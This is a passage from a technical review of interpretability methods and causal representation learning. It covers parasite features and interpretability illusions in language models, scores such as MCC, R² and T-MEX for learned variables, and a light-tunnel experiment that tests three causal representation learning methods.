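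Geiger and colleagues also connect the choice of map to what it means for activations to represent something. For activations to represent the number of the subject, they must carry information about it, the network must use that information for the task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the number. The third criterion suggests a test. Suppose a model wrongly continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If the model uses the proposed variable to pick the verb, the variable should have the value "plural". If its value is "singular", the map probably recovers the correct number but not the variable the model used.

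This test requires judging what counts as an error. An algorithm with the mistake about the cabinets built in would match the model's outputs better than the correct algorithm. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the correct algorithm, which is simpler, may still be the better explanation because it may predict more, but their minimal notion of implementation gives no reason to prefer it.

### The dispute over interpretability illusions

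Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping activations along a direction can change the output as if the swap had changed a variable, when the effect comes through a "dormant parallel pathway".

Suppose a network has two coordinates, d and s. Coordinate d is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, but no later layer uses it. Changing s would change the verb, but s stays at 0 in ordinary runs, where other activations determine the verb. The base input, with a singular subject, then has coordinates (−1, 0), and the source input, with a plural subject, has (1, 0).

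Next, we swap the value along d, the diagonal direction halfway between the two coordinates. The source is 2 units further along d, and the swap adds half of that difference to each coordinate, giving (0, 1). The verb changes because the second coordinate has moved from 0 to 1. That coordinate was 0 in both original runs, so the swap controls the verb by a route that the network doesn't use.

Makelov and colleagues concluded that such swaps need further evidence, not that they are useless. Wu and colleagues objected in a 2024 reply that an effect of this kind isn't necessarily an illusion. A direction that stores a real variable can also have a component that later layers ignore, so finding such a component doesn't prove that the effect is illusory. For example, if singular subjects gave (−1, −1) and plural ones (1, 1), the diagonal would be the right direction to swap, although no later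 layer reads d. The objection is fair, but in these two examples checking whether s differs between singular and plural subjects before any swap distinguishes the cases.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group of researchers, describes a more general problem. A linear map can combine a direction that only separates inputs with one that only steers outputs, so that they look like a single variable that does both. Unlike in the earlier illusion, the network may use both directions in ordinary runs, but for unrelated purposes.

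They begin with a thought experiment that adds one neuron to a layer of a normal English language model. The neuron's value is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the model's outputs don't change. The model still predicts "is" after both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter".

Let g be the new neuron and s the direction that controls the number of the verb, with an invented value of −5 for singular subjects and +5 for plural ones. The man gives (−1, −5) and the woman (1, −5). Now choose an alignment map with the coordinates

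g and s − 5g.

This map is linear and invertible. For the man, the new coordinates are −1 and −5 + 5 = 0. Replacing the man's value of g with the woman's changes them to 1 and 0. To return to the original coordinates, we add 5g to the second coordinate, so s = 0 + 5 = 5 and the model predicts "are". The test therefore suggests that the subject's gender controls the verb's number, even though the gender neuron in this model isn't connected to anything.

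The map does this by holding s − 5g fixed instead of s. The activations after the swap, (1, 5), don't look unusual, because "The women next to the counter" would also produce them.

Rotations are more limited because they can't amplify a difference. Swapping the component along the diagonal between g and s adds 1 to each coordinate and gives (0, −4), so the model still predicts "is". If s had been −0.5 for singular subjects, the same rotation would have changed the prediction. Sutter and colleagues prove a theorem for each kind of map. A linear map can produce a parasite feature if one direction separates the inputs, a different direction steers the output, and the inputs in each group lie close enough together along the first direction. For a rotation, the two groups must also be far apart compared with how much the inputs vary along the steering direction.

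Real language models often already have directions that separate subjects by gender, so no extra neuron has to be added. The researchers looked for parasite features using a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than ordinary distributed alignment search. They trained the map on 400 pairs with singular subjects so that swapping in a feminine subject favoured a plural verb, then tested it on 50 new pairs.

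The map succeeded in Pythia-1B, where it had a stronger effect than a rotation. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap multiplied the odds of the target verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the figures were about 12 and 13, so the rotation did just as well on this nonsensical task. The researchers leave the reason open, but it would be unsafe to assume that ordinary distributed alignment search avoids this problem. For comparison, swapping the subject's real grammatical number in Pythia-1B multiplied the odds by about 74.

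The second experiment is more worrying because its hypothesis is plausible, unlike the idea that gender controls the number of a verb. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, perhaps as schoolchildren do, by carrying a one when the last digits add up to 10 or more. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, but 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If the model has a carry variable, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81.

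Rotations had failed to find such a variable in earlier work. The map, slightly more flexible than a rotation, was trained on 34,400 pairs and tested on 1,000 new sums, and it made the swap work. A researcher who looked only at the accuracy would probably have concluded that Llama carries a one when it adds.

### Checks that can expose a false match

Sutter and colleagues tested the carry result by training the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by 1, by 2 and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. The map reached at least 96.6% accuracy every time. No reasonable method of addition turns a carry into a change of 3, so the success with 10 is weak evidence that the model carries. A randomly initialised copy of the network gives another baseline. If either baseline scores about as high as the hypothesis being tested, the score doesn't support that hypothesis.

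They also deleted the two-dimensional plane that the map had found. If Llama used that plane to carry, its addition should have become much less accurate, because about half of all additions need a carry. Its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random planes. This check isn't conclusive by itself, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

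Looking at the activations before any swap is more informative. The researchers moved the activations to points across the plane and recorded how the output changed. For the subject's actual grammatical number, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions where the model favours singular and plural verbs. For gender and for the carry, the inputs differed along one diagonal of the plane, while the output changed along the other. Similarly, in the example with the extra neuron, s is −5 for both the man and the woman. If the quantity that steers the output is the same in the base and source runs, the swap itself must have created the difference.

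A related check is whether the activations after a swap resemble any that the network produces without intervention. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines swaps that fail this check. The check would detect a dormant pathway like the one in the earlier illusion, but it can miss a parasite feature, because the activations after the swap may be ones the network normally produces for other inputs.

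Test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in more than vocabulary. In another experiment on Llama, Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the topic of a review control its sentiment, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. They tested it on nouns and adjectives absent from training, such as "breakfast" and "impressive". Swapping the topic still made the target sentiment about 37 times more likely relative to the other one. Comparing the algorithm with the model's ordinary outputs would have helped here, since the model is supposed to judge a review by its adjectives, whatever the topic. The same comparison rules out gender as the cause of the verb's number, but it can't rule out the carry, because an algorithm that carries gives the right sums.

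For grammatical number, Solinsky and Pakhomov recommend testing with many verbs and kinds of sentence. A test with only "is" and "are" may pick up features for the tense of "is running" instead of number. They also found one feature that seemed to mark only plural words for people, such as "children", and another that the model used only when other words stood between the subject and the verb. A test with a single pair of sentences could make either feature look like a general variable for "plural", or miss it.

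It makes sense to start with single neurons, then try rotations, and move to more flexible maps only if both fail, with the same baselines for each. A map that fails the checks doesn't prove the variable is absent. Llama may still compute a carry but store it non-linearly, in a form that neither the rotations nor the two-coordinate map could find.

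## Scoring learned variables against known causes

Nobody knows whether Llama has a carry variable, so a test on its addition can only compare one hypothesis with another. Testing is more direct when someone has set and recorded the causes' values, as in a simulation or laboratory experiment. An analyst can then compare an encoder's output for each observation with the recorded values. Choosing a score for this comparison is difficult because the usual scores can be nearly perfect even when the representation mixes the causes or leaves one out.

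### What the usual scores measure

As a formula, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is

MCC = max over π of (1/d) Σ |corr(Zᵢ, Ẑ_π(i))|,

where d is the number of variables, Ẑ stands for the learned coordinates and π is a way of pairing them with the true variables Z. The score uses the pairing with the highest average. An encoder that stores the speeds of two balls in the wrong order, in miles per hour and with a minus sign still has an MCC of 1, as it should, because none of these changes mixes the speeds.

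R² is the share of a true variable's variation that a predictor can explain from the representation:

R² = Var(E[Z | Ẑ]) / Var(Z).

The analyst trains a small network to predict Z from Ẑ and tests it on new observations. An R² of 0 means the network does no better than guessing the average, and a bad predictor can score below 0.

The structural Hamming distance (SHD) between two causal graphs is the number of ordered pairs of variables for which one graph has an arrow and the other doesn't, so 0 is the best score. If the true graph is Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃ and the learned one is Z₁ → Z₂ ← Z₃, the distance is 2, because the learned graph lacks the arrow from Z₂ to Z₃ and has an extra one from Z₃ to Z₂.

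### High scores for the wrong variables

Causes that affect one another are correlated, and the correlation raises the scores. Suppose Z₂ = 3Z₁ + noise, where Z₁ and the noise are independent and both have variance 1. Z₂ then has variance 9 + 1 = 10, and Z₁ accounts for 9 of it. A representation that contains only Z₁ therefore has an R² of 0.90 on Z₂, although it has no information about the noise, which is the only part of Z₂ that doesn't come from Z₁.

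Mixtures score well for the same reason. If Z₂ and Z₃ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, their sum has a correlation of 1.9/√3.8 = 0.97 with Z₂. The table shows how several representations of two normally distributed variables would score. R² is averaged over both variables, and the predictor can be nonlinear.

| Learned coordinates | MCC if Z₂ and Z₃ are independent | MCC if their correlation is 0.9 | R² if their correlation is 0.9 |
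|---|---|---|---|
| Z₂ and Z₃ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2Z₂ + Z₃ and Z₂ + 2Z₃ | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Z₂ + Z₃ and Z₂ − Z₃ | 0.71 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Z₂ and a copy of Z₂ | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Z₂³ and Z₃³ | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

When the causes are correlated, an encoder that omits Z₃ has a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.95, while one that separates the variables perfectly but stores their cubes has an MCC of 0.77. Using rank correlations would raise the second encoder's MCC to 1, but it would not reveal that an encoder had mixed variables or left one out.

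*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) warns that the MCC can't detect such mixtures. The paper slightly overstates the problem by saying the MCC would reach its maximum of 1, which happens only if the mixed variables are perfectly correlated. But a score 0.01 or 0.03 below 1 could be mistaken for ordinary training error.

R² is still useful for checking whether a representation contains the information at all. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026), which studies networks that predict the results of actions, uses it to measure how much of the state a representation retains, regardless of which coordinates hold it. Computing R² at several stages can also show where a network loses information, as Acartürk and colleagues did for their videos of a robot arm. Without the block penalty, the reserved coordinates explained little of the variation in the joint angles, but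 the compressed images and the full set of 32 coordinates both had an R² of 0.77. The encoder had therefore kept the information but put most of it outside the reserved coordinates. Image compression had already removed nearly a quarter of the variation, which no change to the later stages could have restored.

A correct graph doesn't show that the variables are correct either. Yao and colleagues simulated 100 models with three causal variables and replaced the first variable with a mixture of the first and second. LiNGAM, a standard algorithm for finding linear causal relations, still found the correct graph in 77 of them. This was easy because the noise had a weight of at most 0.02 and each cause a weight of at least 1. The second variable was therefore almost an exact multiple of the first, and the mixture was close to a rescaled copy of the first. With more noise, LiNGAM might find the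 correct graph less often, but an SHD of 0 still wouldn't show what each coordinate contains.

If the analyst can set the causes, a simple remedy is to draw them independently for the final test, even if they were correlated in training. A coordinate that encodes only Z₁ then has an R² of 0 on Z₂. The analyst can't do this with most field data, because the causes are already correlated.

### Testing what a coordinate measures

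Yao and colleagues propose a score that works with correlated causes, the Test-based Measurement Exclusivity score, or T-MEX. It treats each learned coordinate as a measuring instrument and checks which true variables affect its reading. For coordinate Ẑⱼ and true variable Zᵢ, a statistical test asks whether

Ẑⱼ is independent of Zᵢ, given all the other true variables.

If the test rejects independence, the analyst draws an arrow from Zᵢ to Ẑⱼ. The analyst also lists the arrows that should exist according to the theory behind the encoder or the needs of the task. T-MEX is the number of arrows that appear in only one of the two sets, so 0 is the best score.

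Suppose again that Z₂ = 3Z₁ + noise and the coordinate holds only Z₁. Among observations with the same Z₁, the coordinate doesn't change with Z₂, so the test should find no arrow from Z₂, whatever the R². If the coordinate instead holds Z₁ + 0.1Z₂, it changes with Z₂ even when Z₁ stays the same, and the test will detect the unwanted arrow if the sample is large enough.

Even a perfect representation will sometimes have a score above 0, because a test at the 5% level finds an arrow that isn't there up to one time in twenty. With ten variables and ten coordinates, 90 of the 100 possible arrows should be absent, so there could be up to 4.5 false arrows on average. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend correcting for multiple tests.

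The main simulation has five variables. Z₁ affects both a treatment Z₄ and an outcome Z₅, so it confounds the treatment's effect on the outcome. The true effect is 1. Z₁ and the outcome also affect Z₂ and Z₃. The analyst sees Z₄ and Z₅ directly but has to recover Z₁ from scrambled data. Model A is an encoder trained for 50,001 steps, and Model B is the same encoder after 51 steps. Model C is Model A altered so that its coordinate for Z₁ also contains 0.2Z₂ − 0.1Z₃. The table gives averages over 50 simulated datasets of 4,096 observations.

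| Model | T-MEX | R² on Z₁ | R² on Z₂ | R² on Z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fully trained | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B: barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| C: deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Model A has an R² of 0.75 on Z₂, a variable it doesn't contain. In the simulation, Z₂ equals 3Z₁ plus noise with variance 3, so Z₁ accounts for 9/12 = 0.75 of the variance in Z₂. Model A's T-MEX of 0.12 is about what chance would produce, since two arrows should be absent and each has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm.

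T-MEX found both unwanted arrows in Model C in every dataset, despite the model's high R² of 0.94 on Z₁. These arrows change the estimated effect. Regressing the outcome on the treatment gives 1.5 without adjustment and 1 with adjustment for Z₁. Adjusting for Model C's coordinate instead gives about 1.22, if Model A's coordinate is −Z₁, an assumption that reproduces the R² values in the table. Yao and colleagues report that, across the three models, the error in the estimated effect was strongly correlated with T-MEX and had no clear relation to R².

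T-MEX counts unwanted arrows without measuring their strength. A leak of 0.001Z₂ adds as much to the score as a leak of 0.2Z₂ if the sample is large enough for the test to detect it, and with a small sample the test may miss both. The score also depends on the choice of test. The one Yao and colleagues use checks whether the average of the coordinate changes with Zᵢ, so it could miss a variable that affects only the spread. No test of this kind can detect every sort of dependence while keeping false alarms at the chosen rate.

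### T-MEX on the ant videos

In the ant experiment, a network recognises grooming and the treatment is a type of particle. T-MEX tests whether the network's prediction depends on the particle once the true behaviour is known. If a classifier produces more false positives for one particle than for the other, its predictions depend on the particle among frames without grooming, and T-MEX is 1. This fault is the right one to test for because unequal false positives can reverse the estimated effect of the treatment.

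Yao and colleagues trained 2,400 classifiers on the embeddings of one pretrained image network and kept those with an accuracy above 80%. Classifiers with a T-MEX of 0 were more accurate on average than those with a T-MEX of 1, and their estimates of the treatment effect were closer to the truth (p = 0.0047). That p-value is probably too low, because the test treats the classifiers as independent. The 2,400 classifiers all used the same videos and embeddings, and came from 240 combinations of settings with ten random seeds each.

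A T-MEX of 0 doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate. Suppose again that each particle has 1,000 frames, with grooming in 100 frames for the first and 60 for the second. A classifier finds 80% of the grooming frames and mislabels 5% of the idle frames as grooming, whichever particle the ants received. It counts 80 + 45 = 125 grooming frames for the first particle and 48 + 47 = 95 for the second, a difference of 30 instead of 40. T-MEX should be 0 because the classifier's predictions depend only on the true behaviour, but its errors shrink the estimated effect by a quarter.

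A laboratory can compute T-MEX from labelled videos that don't represent the whole experiment, as long as the way it chose them doesn't change how predictions depend on the particle and the behaviour. Directly measuring the error in the treatment effect requires labelled videos that do represent the whole experiment, which are harder to get.

### When rescaling matters

Whether a learned variable is good enough also depends on how the analysis uses it. Most guarantees are only that a variable can be recovered up to an invertible transformation, so the encoder may store its logarithm, cube or negative. Yao and colleagues call a representation "causally valid" for a given calculation if replacing the true variables with the learned ones leaves the answer unchanged.

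Rescaling is harmless for a confounder. To adjust for a confounder W, an analyst compares treated and untreated cases that have the same W, then averages over all values of W:

E[Y | do(T = t)] = E_W[ E(Y | W, T = t) ],

where do(T = t) means that someone sets the treatment to t. Suppose W is the severity of an illness, with values 1, 2 and 3, and the encoder stores 1, 8 and 27. Patients with the same severity still have the same stored number, so the comparison groups don't change and neither does the average. Several confounders can even stay mixed within a block, because patients who match on the whole block match on every variable in it.

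The argument requires comparing cases with equal values, and a linear regression doesn't do that. In the simulation with models A, B and C, adjusting for Z₁ by linear regression gives the true effect of 1. If an encoder stored Z₁³, the same regression would give 27/21, or about 1.29, because a linear function of Z₁³ approximates Z₁ poorly. Linear adjustment is unaffected by invertible rescaling only if the rescaling is linear, although Yao and colleagues write that invertible rescaling doesn't affect theirs. With a learned confounder, a flexible regression or matching cases on the stored value is safer.

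Even a change of units in a recovered treatment or outcome alters the estimated effect. If raising Z₁ by one unit raises Z₂ by *a* units, and the encoder stores α₁Z₁ and α₂Z₂, the estimated effect is (α₂/α₁)*a*. When a 200-gram ball hits a 100-gram one, each extra centimetre per second of the first adds 1.33 centimetres per second to the second. An encoder that stores a tenth of the first speed and minus twice the second would give an effect of −20 × 1.33, or about −27. The wrong sign and size cannot be detected from the unlabelled data. If the rescaling is nonlinear, the effect in the new units may not be constant.

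Estimating an average effect on a recovered variable therefore requires some labelled values to fix the variable's scale, as the ant researchers had for grooming. Without them, one can still estimate quantities that don't depend on scale, such as the mutual information between the variables under intervention. This measures how much knowing the setting of one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It can show that the first ball's speed strongly affects the second's, but not by how many centimetres per second.

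### A light tunnel with five known causes

Most tests of causal representation learning use simulated data, which a method's inventors often generate to satisfy its assumptions. Chen and colleagues describe a dilemma between realism and precision, because the causes are known exactly in simple synthetic data but usually not in tests on real tasks. Gamella, Bing and Runge avoided this dilemma with a small optical experiment in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025).

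The apparatus, introduced in *The Causal Chambers* (2024), is a closed tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end and a camera at the other. Two polarizers, filters that pass light vibrating in one direction, sit between them on rotating frames. A computer sets the five causes that a method has to recover: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights (R, G and B) and the angles of the two polarizers (θ₁ and θ₂). The data include the camera's images and measurements of the light intensity at three positions, the lamp's current and each polarizer's angle.

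A simple model in *The Causal Chambers* gives the colour that reaches the camera as

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) × (R, G, B) / 255.

In this model, two polarizers let all the light through when aligned, half of it at 45 degrees to each other, and none at 90 degrees. If the model were complete, no encoder could recover the inputs from the images, because a lamp set to (200, 100, 60) behind polarizers 45 degrees apart would look the same as one set to (100, 50, 30) behind aligned polarizers, and turning both polarizers together would not change the image.

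In the real tunnel, the polarizers dim some colours more than others, an effect that becomes visible near 90 degrees. Reflections from their frames also form a halo around the edge of the image, from which each angle can be inferred. A small network trained on 5,000 labelled images predicted all five inputs on new images, with an R² of 0.976 on the data used for two of the methods and 0.914 on the data used for the third. So the images contain information about all five causes, though some of the evidence for the angles is faint.

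Real recordings also contain noise. The lamp's flicker, at 2,000 times a second, interacts with the camera and the sensors, and the polarizers change how much the noise matters. For comparison, Gamella and colleagues built a noise-free simulator that computes the sensor readings from physical formulas and generates the images with a neural network trained on 108,900 real images.

### Three methods on real and simulated light

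The researchers tested one method from each of three families and generated the inputs to satisfy each method's assumptions as closely as possible. They used different data and measures for each method, so the scores aren't comparable between methods.

For the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, the inputs followed linear causal relations with normally distributed noise. Each of five interventions shifted the average of one input, and the method received 10,000 images for each intervention and 10,000 with no intervention. The table shows averages over five random seeds.

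| Score | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| MCC (1 is best) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| SHD (0 is best) | 7.6 | 2.0 |

The method outputs a strength for every possible arrow, and Gamella and colleagues kept as many of the strongest arrows as the true graph has, which requires knowing the true graph. Because both graphs have the same number of arrows, a distance of 2 means that one arrow is reversed or in the wrong place, and 7.6 means that nearly four are, in a graph that can have at most ten. The simulated MCC may be slightly too high, because the inputs affected one another and correlation can raise the score, but the difference between 0.891 and 0.285 is far too large for that to matter.

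CITRIS trained on a sequence of 80,000 images, with a record of which input someone had changed at each step. Red and the first polarizer drifted at random, green followed red, and blue followed green. The second polarizer turned towards the first when blue was brighter than red, and away from it otherwise. The researchers computed the final scores on 1,000 new settings, drawing all five inputs independently so that correlations between them could not raise the scores.

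CITRIS assigns a group of coordinates to each cause. The average R² for predicting a cause from its own group was 0.092 on real images and 0.120 on simulated ones, where 1 would be perfect. The highest R² for predicting a cause from a group not assigned to it was 0.620 and 0.636, respectively, where 0 would be perfect. The representation therefore contained enough information to predict at least one cause fairly well, but that information was in the wrong group.

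The multi-view method is meant to recover what two kinds of recording share. The image depends on all five inputs, the current and the first two light sensors depend only on the lamp's colours, and each angle sensor depends on one polarizer. Pairing images with those light sensors should therefore recover the three colours, and pairing images with an angle sensor should recover that polarizer's angle.

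It recovered the colours reasonably well. With one choice of settings, R² was 0.81 for red, 0.71 for green and 0.88 for blue. R² was also 0.64 for the angle of the second polarizer, which that pair of recordings doesn't share. But the inputs were correlated, so an encoder that held only the colours could also predict the angle to some extent. The researchers have since corrected a statement in the original paper about this use of R².

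The method failed on the angles, though they should have been easier because each angle sensor measures its angle almost directly. With the same settings, R² was about 0.38 for each angle, averaged over two encoders. The encoder for the angle sensor had learned the angle, but the one for the images had not. The method thus did better on the colours, which violated its assumption that different inputs always give different sensor readings, than on the angles, which satisfied it.

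The abstract published in July 2025 stated that all three methods failed to recover the causes. The corrected version is slightly milder, stating that they failed to consistently recover them.

### Finding the reason for each failure

Gamella and colleagues distinguish two reasons for failure. One is misspecification, where the data break an assumption of the method, so even perfect training might give the wrong variables. The other is optimisation failure, where the data fit the assumptions but training doesn't find the solution. The simulator helps tell them apart because it removes the noise and keeps everything else roughly the same.

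For the contrastive method, they blame misspecification in the form of noise, which they suggest makes it hard to detect which images come from an intervention. The method relies on detecting this. The real and simulated images also differ in more than noise, because the simulator smooths out fine details of the halo, so adding realistic noise to the simulated images would be a cleaner test. Tuning didn't solve the problem, since the best of 54 combinations of settings scored only 0.36 on real images.

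Noise can't be the main reason for CITRIS's poor results. The method has several parts that train together, and Gamella and colleagues suspect that a fault in one, such as an encoder that misses one input, spreads to the others. They tried a different prior, twice as many passes through the data and a fixed assignment of coordinates to causes, but none of these helped. They left out a check that the original work used to select the best model during training, because it requires knowing the true causes, but they saw no sign in the training scores that this mattered. A tunnel experiment with only the three colours might narrow down the fault, but they left that for later work.

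The multi-view method also performed about the same on both kinds of image. Gamella and colleagues conjecture that the colours are easy to find because a camera image already has separate red, green and blue channels, while the angles leave subtler traces. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and they can't rule out a mixture of misspecification and optimisation failure for either CITRIS or the multi-view method.

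Two of the three methods therefore struggled even with clean, simulated images from a very simple device, which Gamella and colleagues describe as a reproducibility problem. Faulty copies of the methods probably don't explain this, because the researchers used the original code where they could, consulted the inventors of two methods and first repeated synthetic experiments from the original papers. The methods worked on the kind of data their inventors had used but failed on other data that should have been no harder. The tested methods may even have been more likely than others to succeed, since they were chosen based on whose inventors had published usable code or would share it.

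### Limits of the tunnel test

The tunnel can test assumptions about how causes become images, but not assumptions about how causes affect one another, because a program chose the lamp settings and the angles, including every relation between them. If the program makes the green setting depend linearly on the red one, the data will satisfy a method's assumption of linear relations, whether or not any real system behaves that way.

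Gamella and colleagues point out that passing the test wouldn't guarantee success elsewhere. They consider failure more informative, because a method that fails on a simple, tightly controlled device can be expected to fail on a complicated one. That is a reasonable default, but it depends on what makes a problem hard. The tunnel's physics is simple, yet the polarizer angles are partly hidden in a faint halo. A method that misses them might still find the position of a large object in a messier scene. The results also come from one method in each family, and others in the same family may handle noise better.

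No later method for causal representation learning seems to have passed the test by December 2026. Meanwhile, researchers have used the tunnel for tasks that don't require recovering the five hidden inputs. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results in finding the causal graph, but its model receives variables that the tunnel has already measured. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) uses the sensor readings to test whether a classifier still works when conditions change. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) studies a similar question for predicting numbers, and also uses the images, after a pretrained network has turned them into embeddings.

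Researchers still mostly use simulations to test newer methods that try to recover hidden causes. Li and colleagues used simulated scenes in May 2026 because true causes are hard to obtain for real data, and Acartürk and colleagues used a simulated robot arm in October. The tunnel's recordings, its true inputs and the simulator are all public, so researchers can run the same comparison on new methods without building the tunnel.
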